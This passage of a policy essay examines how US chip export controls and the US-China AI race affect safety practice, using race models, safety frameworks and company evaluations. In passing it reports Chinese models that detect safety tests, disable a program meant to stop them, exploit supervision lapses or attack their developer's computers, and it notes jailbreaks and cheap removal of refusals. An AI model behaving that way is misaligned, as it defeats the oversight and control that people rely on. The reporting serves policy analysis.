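The lower cutoff is the extra growth that each firm gets if both race, and the upper is what a firm gains from its own extra speed. If α is 20 percent a year, β is 10 percent and g is one half, the cutoffs are 5 and 10 percent. If the risk is below 5 percent, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, and no agreement to pace will last. If it is above 10 percent, racing can't go on permanently, because a firm gains by slowing down for a time even if its rival doesn't.

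Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing can last. If the firms had to choose a speed once and for all, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, since each would gain by racing no matter what the other did. Pacing can last because each firm knows that the other would notice a burst of speed and respond. Faster safety progress lets firms sustain pacing at lower levels of risk. If g rises to three quarters, the cutoffs fall to 2.5 and 5 percent. In this model, safety research lets careful firms move faster, whereas in Stafford and colleagues' model it makes a reckless deployment more tempting.

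In the 2013 model, teams can't react to what they learn, so information mainly shows them when to cut corners. In this model, it also lets a firm detect when a rival speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh show that the longer firms can hide their progress, the harder pacing is to sustain. In the example above, with future profits discounted at 15 percent a year, firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to about a year if the risk of disaster is 5.5 percent, and nearly five years if it is 7 percent. The 15 weeks between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the public release of a similar model would be short enough in both cases, but the margin depends entirely on these illustrative numbers.

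The model assumes that firms care about disaster only because it ends their profits. If they also counted the public's losses, pacing would be easier to sustain. The model also assumes that everyone knows where safe development ends. If two governments disagreed about this, each could believe that it was pacing and the other was racing.

### Many firms, weak control and useful safety work

Most of these models have two competitors, but the actual race has several firms in each country. Under the 2013 formulas, if enmity is 1 and μ is 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42 to 67 percent with full information, and from zero to 60 percent with no information.

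Adding firms also changes which gap matters, because the leader's safety depends on its distance from the second-best team, wherever that team is. If the two best developers are both American, the distance to the best Chinese model has no effect on the leader's safety. The leader might then cut corners because of a competitor in the same city, even with China years behind. However, the 2013 model gives every pair of teams the same enmity, and an American company may feel quite differently about losing to a Chinese company than to another American one.

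Models of states assume that a government can decide what its developers do. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that elections and other domestic contests can pull a government away from the choice that best serves the country in the long run. A government may also want to pause but fail to make its companies obey. In the stag hunt where C is 2, A pauses only if it is at least 79 percent confident that B will pause too. If A is 90 percent sure that B's government is sincere, but gives that government only an 80 percent chance of controlling its developers, its confidence in a pause is 72 percent. That is below the threshold, so A races even though it mostly trusts B's government.

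Most of the models also treat safety only as a loss of speed. Some safety work improves the product, because a coding agent that ignores its instructions is dangerous and hard to sell. The 2013 model can allow for this if each unit of safety takes away only a fraction k of a point. The leader's safety then becomes gap / (k × e), up to a maximum of 1. If safety work makes up for half the speed it takes away, k is 0.5, and in the first example the leader's safety doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. Research on rare disasters is less likely to make up for lost speed, since few customers would notice the benefit, so competition may still lead companies to neglect it while they spend heavily on making their models reliable.

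## Does denial make either side cut safety corners?

In these models, how careful the competitors are depends partly on the gap between them and on how much the one behind would hate to lose. Export controls change both. Supporters of denial focus on the gap and expect American developers to be more careful if China falls further behind. Critics expect the added hostility to make both countries take more risks.

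Testing either claim requires comparing how careful each side is now with how careful it would be if Washington had never imposed the restrictions. Comparing 2026 with 2022 can't isolate their effect, because nearly everything else about AI has changed as well. Care also has to be measured by a developer's precautions relative to what its models can do. A Chinese developer that skips tests because it is short of chips has become less careful, but it may still be less dangerous if the same shortage keeps its models a year behind. The two sides could also move in opposite directions, with American companies testing more and Chinese ones less.

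### How denial could buy time for safety

Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). On this view, if controls add three months to the lead, American developers can spend three more months on precautions without falling behind. Chip controls probably can extend the lead, since Epoch AI doubts in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that learning from the leader can make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

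*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) estimates how long a leader can pause to do safety research before a follower catches up. In its model, the follower starts six months behind and progresses partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's advances. There is less to absorb as the gap closes, so the follower takes 12 months to catch up. In the model, a pause of that length lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 80 percent to 29 percent.

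If hardware restrictions slow the follower's own research by a quarter, the leader can pause for 13.5 months and the risk falls to 24 percent. If better security halves the rate at which the follower absorbs advances, the pause can last 15.2 months and the risk falls to 18 percent. Reducing either source of progress by 10 percent adds about 0.6 months to the pause. Gan takes the high starting risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses it as an illustration. Gan also assumes that the leader uses the extra time for safety, but a real leader might use it to stay further ahead.

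Chip controls might also leave fewer competitors near the frontier. In the 2013 race model, with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, cutting the number of teams from five to three lowers the risk of disaster from 67 to 53 percent if teams know every team's capability, and from 60 to 33 percent if they know none, not even their own. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also finds that each laboratory races harder when there are more of them, because each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. But chip controls remove only Chinese competitors, so an American company with American rivals close behind it has much the same reason to hurry as before.

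A rival short of chips also reaches dangerous capabilities later, when people may know more about controlling them. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research at the leader's normal rate makes every later model about 64 percent less dangerous. The follower learns at half that rate, so a year's delay would make its models about 40 percent less dangerous. This benefit depends on the follower continuing its safety work while it waits for chips, and critics of denial doubt that it would.

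### How it could make both sides less careful

Capability research, safety research and paying customers all use the same chips. Customers bring in revenue and better models bring in customers, so a company that loses chips will be tempted to cut safety research first. Gan assumes that a developer at full speed gives half its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety and the rest to customers. If the developer lost 5 percent of its chips and protected everything else, it would have no compute left for safety. Under Gan's assumptions, its safety knowledge would still grow, but half as fast, because some of that knowledge comes from ordinary work.

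Testing a finished model takes much less computing than training it. Suppose a developer puts DeepSeek's V3 through 10,000 tests that each use a million fragments of text. Producing a fragment takes about two operations for each of the 37 billion parameters in use, so the tests take about 7.4 × 10^20 operations, or roughly 0.02 percent of what V3's training took. Chips work less efficiently when they generate text, but even if the tests needed ten times as much computing, that would be only about 0.2 percent of the training total. A shortage of chips is therefore a poor excuse for skipping tests, though it better explains neglect of alignment research, which can require training many models just to compare methods.

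A laggard may also cut corners on safety, though in the model of Stafford and colleagues it does so only if it is close enough to have a chance of winning. Very strict controls could therefore make China more cautious by leaving it no such chance. Leaky controls, as American ones have been so far, could leave it just close enough to take the risk.

The controls give Beijing reason to fear what the United States would do if it won the race. In March 2023, five months after the first chip rule, Xi accused Western countries led by the United States of "containment, encirclement and suppression". Chinese leaders had already feared containment for years, and the controls gave them good evidence for that fear.

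Export controls may also have encouraged secrecy. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that Chinese owners now reveal less about their supercomputers to avoid American scrutiny, particularly if they use smuggled chips. Secrecy makes it harder for either country to notice if the other abandons its safety precautions.

Rendall and colleagues expect racing to make joint safety research much harder. American export controls generally don't cover published research, so the law is not the main obstacle. Scientists in both countries can read each other's safety papers, but they need more trust to share unpublished methods or the details of a failure. Denial hasn't ended all cooperation, as September's agreement on AI incidents shows.

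Denial can also leave the leader with less to trade. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a deal in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal needs no outside enforcer because each side does better by keeping it. When the rewards for winning are high, though, it works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. Controls could widen the gap between close rivals enough to make the deal work, or so much that it no longer would.

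The restricting country has its own reason to hurry if it expects its lead to end. If Chinese chipmakers catch up after 2030, American officials could use the years before then either to be careful or to finish first. Rhodium Group describes supporters of strict controls who stress how short this period is, which can justify speed as easily as caution. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that governments that give up safety to stay ahead accept permanent risks for temporary benefits.

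### From a six-month lead to a nine-month lead

In the two-team rule of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety equals the gap divided by enmity, so a wider gap and greater enmity could offset each other. If full precautions again take 30 months, a six-month lead is a gap of 0.2, and the nine-month lead that Ahmed thinks possible is a gap of 0.3.

| | Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
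|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Wider gap, same hostility | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Wider gap, more hostility | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Wider gap, extreme hostility | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 67% |
| Gap closes, hostility remains | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 87% |

If the controls only widen the gap, the risk falls from 60 to 40 percent. If they also raise enmity to 0.9, the risk rises to 67 percent. Because the gap has grown by half, enmity can also grow by half, from 0.5 to 0.75, before it cancels the benefit.

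The last row illustrates the fear of critics such as Jensen Huang that denial will eventually produce a stronger Chinese chip industry. The lead shrinks to three months, but Chinese leaders still remember that the US tried to hold their country back. Someone who judged the controls only by their first few years would miss this.

The enmity in this formula is the laggard's, because the leader cuts safety only to avoid being overtaken by a laggard that skimps on it. So if the United States leads, American safety depends partly on how much China expects to lose from an American win. A credible American promise to share AI's benefits with China could lead American developers to take fewer risks, even if Americans' feelings about China stayed the same.

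Nobody can measure enmity on this scale, so the table can't show whether the controls have helped. It does show that a longer lead is not proof of greater safety, although supporters of denial sometimes treat it as such.

### When the loser's AI is dangerous too

The two-team model leaves out any disaster caused by the loser. That is a serious omission when the model is applied to export controls, because the restricted country will still have powerful AI.

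According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the laggard's safety in this model is 1 − e times the leader's. Suppose the laggard also switches on its AI, and the two systems succeed or fail independently. Before the controls, the chance that both work safely is 0.4 × 0.2, or 8 percent. With the wider gap and unchanged enmity, it is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 percent. The controls still help, but a rise in enmity to about 0.64 is now enough to cancel the gain, because enmity makes both teams less careful. These figures are rough because teams that expected both systems to run would choose different levels of safety.

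Gan's results change even more. The fall from 80 to 29 percent assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI to defend against it. If both programmes run to completion, a 12-month pause by the leader lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. If the follower did safety research at the leader's normal rate, the risk after the pause would be 62 percent. If the follower kept its slower rate but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47 percent.

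On these assumptions, improving Chinese safety is worth far more than adding a month or two to an American pause. A policy that slowed China slightly but stopped it from learning American safety methods would probably do more harm than good. But Gan's model sets the follower's safety effort in advance, so it can't show whether losing chips would reduce that effort.

### How Chinese developers use scarce chips

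Chinese developers openly complain about compute shortages. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Justin Lin, then a leader of Alibaba's Qwen team, said OpenAI spends heavily on research for future models, while at Alibaba "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources". eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and leading start-ups saw limits to China's progress. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, written after a tour of Chinese laboratories, concludes that compute shortages were holding them back, and cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry.

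These accounts support the first step of the critics' argument, that a shortage of chips limits research, but they don't show that it limits safety research more than other research. Lin was talking about research on future models in general, and developers rarely publish how much compute they give to safety.

Chinese companies have also found ways to cope with the chip shortage that don't require less testing. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes them competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. A shortage can also leave more time for tests. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects losing its overseas compute to double the time between its releases. Its engineers would then have fewer chips but twice as long to examine each model, though a company that was already late might be less willing to delay a release over a bad result.

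A simpler explanation for weak safety research in China may be that laboratories there have other priorities, and would have them even with unlimited chips. A researcher quoted in The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* said that Chinese laboratories had focused mainly on capability benchmarks, while Western ones such as Anthropic had invested heavily in alignment.

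Plenty of compute doesn't guarantee safety research either. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on controlling superintelligence. Fortune reported the following May that the team had never received anything close to that, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

### The missing before-and-after study

Nobody appears to have published a study that isolates the effect of the controls on safety practice in either country, and such a study would be difficult to do. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first chip rule of October 2022, so developers in both countries began most of their chatbot safety testing after the controls were in place. China's regulations on generative AI followed in August 2023. A change in Chinese testing since 2022 could come from the chip rules, the domestic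 regulations or the models' far greater abilities.

The new rule on remote access offers a better opportunity to study this. Some Chinese developers depend heavily on chips rented from data centres abroad, and others don't. If Washington refuses the licences those data centres will need from February, researchers could compare how the two groups' testing changes. They would need to record current practice before then, and to separate the effect of losing chips from the effect of the delays that follow.

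The closest thing to direct evidence so far is a laboratory game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race in pairs. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

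The experiment didn't confirm its preregistered hypotheses. Players were no more careful when the maximum chance of a setback was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often. When both players had just chosen safe development, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and it disappeared among players who had just made an unsafe choice.

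The more reliable finding was that players were much more likely to take a risk after their opponent had taken one. If governments and companies behave similarly, visible American haste could make Chinese developers less careful, whether or not they have enough chips. But nobody in the game lost resources because of a rival's policy, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so the results apply only loosely to export controls.

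There is also little sign that denial has made American developers more careful. In July some outside testers said they were getting days instead of weeks to study new models before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Testers often share a single restricted connection to a model, and large tests are becoming too expensive for them. American companies were giving testers this little time and access while the US had several times China's compute. Competition among American companies is a likely reason, and chip controls don't reduce it.

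China's closeness to the United States in AI gives Americans an argument against slowing down. Captain Compliance's *AI Labs Want to Slow Risky Model Testing*, a summary of Politico reporting, links the apparent strength of Chinese models such as Kimi K3 to American reluctance to slow down. It quotes Justin Boitano of Nvidia, who said that if the United States slowed down, "the rest of the world isn't going to slow down". A clearly wider gap would weaken that argument, though people who profit from speed might find other reasons not to slow down.

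### Threatening to sabotage the leader

A country that can't catch up can gamble or give up, but it can also try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose turning this danger into a source of stability by having states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI, so that none of them tries. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war.

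The threat would escalate in steps. A state would first spy on its rival's AI projects. If it saw a dangerous bid for superintelligence, it could covertly corrupt the model's training, then openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb it. The paper recommends that governments agree on these steps in advance and build data centres away from cities, so that an attack on one would be less likely to start a wider war.

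This strategy treats AI chips like the ingredients of nuclear and chemical weapons, and would use export controls and security features built into the chips to keep them away from terrorists and other rogue actors. It relies mainly on the threat of sabotage against a rival superpower.

If the threat of sabotage worked, it could make both sides more careful. A government that expected its rival to sabotage a secret rush to superintelligence would have a reason to move slowly and let the rival see what it was doing. The laggard would have less reason to take risks with its own AI, because it could stop the leader without overtaking it.

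Denial could make the laggard too willing to carry out the threat of sabotage. In the two-team model, the laggard values its own safe win at 1 and letting the leader finish at (1 − e) times the leader's safety, where e is enmity. The value of letting the leader finish is 0.2 before the controls, with an enmity of 0.5, but about 0.03 with the wider gap and an enmity of 0.9. Apart from retaliation, the laggard then has almost nothing to lose from sabotage. Bauschard similarly argues that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it is running out of time to act, and cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that Beijing might respond by moving against Taiwan or disrupting American AI projects.

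Critics doubt that the nuclear comparison holds. In an April 2025 essay, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued that states can't see enough of each other's AI progress, that sabotage may not stop it, and that there is no clear line between acceptable and unacceptable development. Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, the start of recursive self-improvement might look like an ordinary week at a laboratory. Nuclear deterrence also threatens retaliation after an attack, while with AI the state making the threat has to attack first, based on its guess about where a rival's research will lead.

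Stuxnet, the best-known case of covert sabotage, supports their doubts. The computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. A company that lost a training run could likewise restart from a saved copy of the model, and would probably guard the next attempt better.

The threat of sabotage could also make AI development less safe, because a government that feared it might scatter its chips among hidden sites, keep outside testers away and try to finish before its rival noticed. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival. A threat to bomb data centres is most believable once one country's AI is visibly improving itself, but by then the other may have very little time to act.

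## What the record shows about safety in both countries

American and Chinese developers and their governments have often had to choose between speed and safety. Those who choose speed tend to give the foreign rival as their reason. That doesn't prove the rivalry caused the choice, because an American company may fear another American company more, and some politicians would oppose AI regulation even if China had no AI industry.

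### China as an argument against regulation

California's SB 1047 was the first American bill that would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety before release. In 2024, according to Transformer, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Legislators passed it anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest models and ignored how risky their uses were, and he didn't mention China. The companies that opposed the bill also had a self-interested motive, since it would have let the state sue them.

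In May 2025 the Senate commerce committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, said the way to beat China was to innovate faster and not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Two years earlier Altman had proposed that a government agency license powerful models. Competition with China could explain his change of position, but so could OpenAI's growth and a new administration that disliked regulation.

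Two weeks after the hearing, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025) reported that President Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order against state AI laws, and that New York's governor signed such a law the same month. California had already passed a milder successor to SB 1047, which requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. The China argument has therefore helped keep federal rules weak, but it has not stopped states from passing their own.

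*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, calls the thinking behind these campaigns the "Regulation Sacrifice". Governments give up oversight now in the hope of winning first and regulating later. The paper argues that this makes sense only if deregulation produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first adds more security than weak oversight takes away.

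Abiri cites the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models as evidence against a lasting lead. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. These scores exaggerate how far China caught up because the test is easy, but an actual lead of about half a year still isn't the lasting advantage that the Regulation Sacrifice requires.

It is harder to say how much regulation slows developers. Much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and one review that Abiri cites found that these rules generally had little effect on competitiveness. AI develops faster than the industries in those studies. A licence that took six months to obtain could erase the American lead, whereas publishing a safety plan takes almost no time. The race with China is therefore some reason to oppose slow government approval, but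 very little reason to oppose the disclosure laws that California and New York have passed.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Many developers publish a safety framework, a document that lists dangerous abilities and the safeguards each would require. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) identifies 13 organisations with such frameworks. At least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) compare their models' risks with those of competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. These comparisons could let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker ones.

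OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions for using the clause the company added in April 2025. OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

The reasoning behind these clauses is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if criminals can get the same help from another. Williams and colleagues point out that this reasoning doesn't apply to accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice, the harm grows with the number of users, so a second careless company adds to it. Companies also struggle to judge a competitor's safeguards from outside, since some are secret.

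Small concessions can also add up. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each accepts up to 10 percent more risk than the other's latest model carries. After eight releases, the risk could more than double. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its competitor would prevent this if both companies made and kept it.

The clauses refer to competitors in general, and Anthropic broadened its own in October 2024, before DeepSeek's R1 drew wide attention to Chinese competition. They are evidence that competition weakens promises, but not that competition with China in particular does.

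### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made the most widely discussed change to a safety framework on 24 February 2026. Since 2023 the company had promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low, and to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) omits that promise. It separates the precautions the company will take whatever others do from stricter ones that the company recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to take alone.

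The main reason Anthropic gives is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others continued, it argues, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

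Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in a post announcing the change. First, tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for example, the company supported a laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the end. Second, the government had turned its attention from safety to competitiveness. Third, any company would need government help to meet the strictest security standard, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers.

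The post doesn't mention China. Anthropic would have faced nearly the same problem if its only competitors had been OpenAI and Google. The rivalry with China may have contributed indirectly to the problem, since politicians use it to justify the lack of regulation that Anthropic complained about.

The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because a footnote already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic used to plan strict future safeguards that it could relax if others didn't follow, but it now plans weaker ones that it will strengthen if others do the same. Safeguards already in place will stay. Williams and Freund first disliked the change but came to prefer it to a promise the company probably wouldn't have kept. They still worry that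 other companies will use it as an excuse.

One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies, was harsher and wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The index also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparably powerful one. The delay would last until the company can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. Export controls that slow only China wouldn't meet that condition while American competitors stay close behind. The company can also pause voluntarily, and in November it delayed training its next model.

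### What Chinese rules cover

China has had binding national rules on generative AI since 15 August 2023, while the United States still has no comparable federal law. The Chinese rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use. Developers must use lawful training data and uphold "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, its developer must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

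A technical standard that goes with the rules lists 31 risks. They include political content, discrimination, theft of trade secrets, violations of personal rights and unreliable answers, but not an AI system escaping human control. The standard also requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of answers, at least 90 percent must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse.

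Developers seem to focus their effort on the areas officials check. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

Competition may have softened these rules. Beijing's first draft would have required a licence for every service and made developers guarantee that answers were true. The final version dropped both but kept the political requirements. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* treats this as a Chinese version of the Regulation Sacrifice, though Abiri admits that outsiders must infer Beijing's motives from public statements. A government that only wanted a profitable AI industry might have made the same changes.

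China's guidance on the most severe risks is voluntary. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that the third version of the government's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2026, explicitly covers loss of control. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, published a framework for managing frontier risks that resembles American ones. A year later the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had still not published frameworks of their own.

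Chinese companies have also published few safety tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found safety results for only 31 models, or 3.6 percent, and only nine of those had results at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). So many releases from nine companies must include many minor versions, which makes the percentage look worse. Companies may also test privately or give their results only to regulators. The low figure is therefore stronger evidence of secrecy than of a lack of testing, but outsiders can't check unpublished tests.

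### The turn towards safety in late 2026

Several Chinese companies changed their practice in the months after that count ended. Thorbecke and Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, describe these steps:

| Developer | What it did |
|---|---|
| Tencent | Published an 81-page safety report on its Hy4 model, including outside tests of frontier risks |
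| DeepSeek | Commissioned outside tests of whether V4 Pro could escape human control, then published a policy on severe risks |
| Moonshot | Reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Z.ai | Reviewed GLM-5.3's security before releasing its weights in stages |
| Alibaba | Added safeguards to its new flagship and kept the more powerful version closed |
| MiniMax | Removed some abilities from the public version of its M4 model |

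MiniMax had good reason to be careful, because in the company's own tests M4 broke published encryption methods that nobody was known to have broken, and found ways to attack the company's computers. MiniMax then strengthened its defences.

Several motives may explain these steps. Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, points to debates abroad about AI risk, Chinese officials' plans for a law covering AI's whole life cycle, and the Communist Party's dislike of anything it can't control. Foreign scrutiny could have influenced Moonshot. In July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting cyberattacks, and Moonshot reduced its cyberattack abilities in a later version. The timing suggests a link, but it doesn't show why Moonshot acted.

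Other motives have little to do with safety. Alibaba can charge more for a model that nobody else can run. MiniMax plans to offer M4's restricted abilities to selected Chinese research institutions, which protects the public and also keeps a valuable tool in China. Global Times, the state-run newspaper that published Ma's article, presents the changes as proof of Chinese responsibility.

The models still have serious weaknesses. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that a Chinese safety group found better controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier versions. But the group found that the model could still switch off a program designed to stop it, exploit lapses in supervision, and obey deceptive instructions during long tasks.

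### Comparing the two countries

The most striking measured difference comes from a September 2025 evaluation by CAISI, a US government body, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. When testers made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a trick for getting a model to ignore its safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of them and the American models with 8 percent, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. AI agents built on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions from an attacker.

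Howard Lutnick, whose Commerce Department includes CAISI, used the results to declare that "American AI dominates", which is one more reason to be wary of the agency's choice of tests. But a gap between 94 and 8 percent is too wide to dismiss for that reason, and anyone can download the DeepSeek models and check. The larger problem is that the results are dated, because DeepSeek has since released several newer models.

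The British and American study of Kimi K3 is more recent, and national bias is less of a concern because Britain took part. However, the testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. The study therefore shows that Kimi K3's safeguards were weak, but not how much better the American ones were.

The Future of Life Institute looks at companies' conduct as well as their models. For the July 2026 index, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts graded nine companies. An A is worth 4 points and an F nothing. The overall scores below include those from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and the last two columns give July's grades for present harms and for preparing to control far more powerful AI:

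| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D- | F |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | C- | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | D- | F |

The ninth company, Mistral of France, came last with 0.33. The best American companies are well ahead, but nationality is a poor guide to how the rest rank. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored higher overall than Elon Musk's xAI, and they also beat Meta on current harms. The current harms score relies heavily on models' results in safety tests, while most of the other scores depend on what companies publish about themselves.

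The index therefore tends to reward openness. The institute gave the experts an explanation of Chinese regulation to reduce this bias, but it still can't tell whether a company does little on safety or just discloses little. The institute's campaign against superintelligence also affects the grades, since one of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban. The July scores came too early to reflect the Chinese companies' recent changes, so the next edition will be a useful test of those changes.

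On the Chinese side, Concordia AI launched a monitoring platform in November 2025 that runs the same tests on leading models from both countries, covering cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It scores what a model can do and how well it refuses dangerous requests, then combines the two scores into a measure of risk. This is sensible because a weak model with poor safeguards may be less dangerous than a strong one with good safeguards. Concordia advises on AI safety in China and helped write the Shanghai framework, so it has some interest in showing that Chinese safety work is serious.

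### Models that nobody can recall

A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban users and add filters. It can also withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable in June. These measures stop working once people can download the weights and run the model themselves. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall links the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models to the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer.

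Users can also train a downloaded model a little further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues did this to Meta's largest Llama 2 model for less than $200. Meta had spent millions of dollars on the model and had no way to prevent this.

The Republican-led House Committee on Homeland Security found that Chinese open-weight models are already widespread in the American economy but that much of their use is hard to track. It also warned that the models may behave in ways ordinary tests don't detect, and compared them to the Chinese telecoms equipment that Congress paid billions of dollars to replace. The comparison supports tracking who depends on Chinese products, but a model is usually much easier to replace than a telephone network.

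Developers of open models have to do their most important safety work before release. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, and they can test a version with its refusals removed, because some user will soon make one. In August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019, OpenAI trained test versions to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It released the models after concluding that they would add little to the dangers of existing open models, some of which were Chinese.

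Google DeepMind's framework allows weaker protection against model theft if public models with weaker security can already do much the same things. An open release in one country can therefore lower the standard for a developer in the other. Clauses that tie a developer's safeguards to what its competitors do could have the same effect.

Open weights also shorten the time defenders have to prepare. If Chinese open models are about six months behind, a model with hacking abilities that American companies restrict today could be free to download by next summer. In July, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a whole company network in one of ten attempts. Recent Chinese decisions to remove hacking abilities or delay releases could protect Americans as much as Chinese people.

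Openness has safety benefits too. Outsiders can examine an open model without the developer's permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. Thorbecke reports that a Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found early, measurable signs of abilities that could lead to a loss of control.

### Which competition mattered

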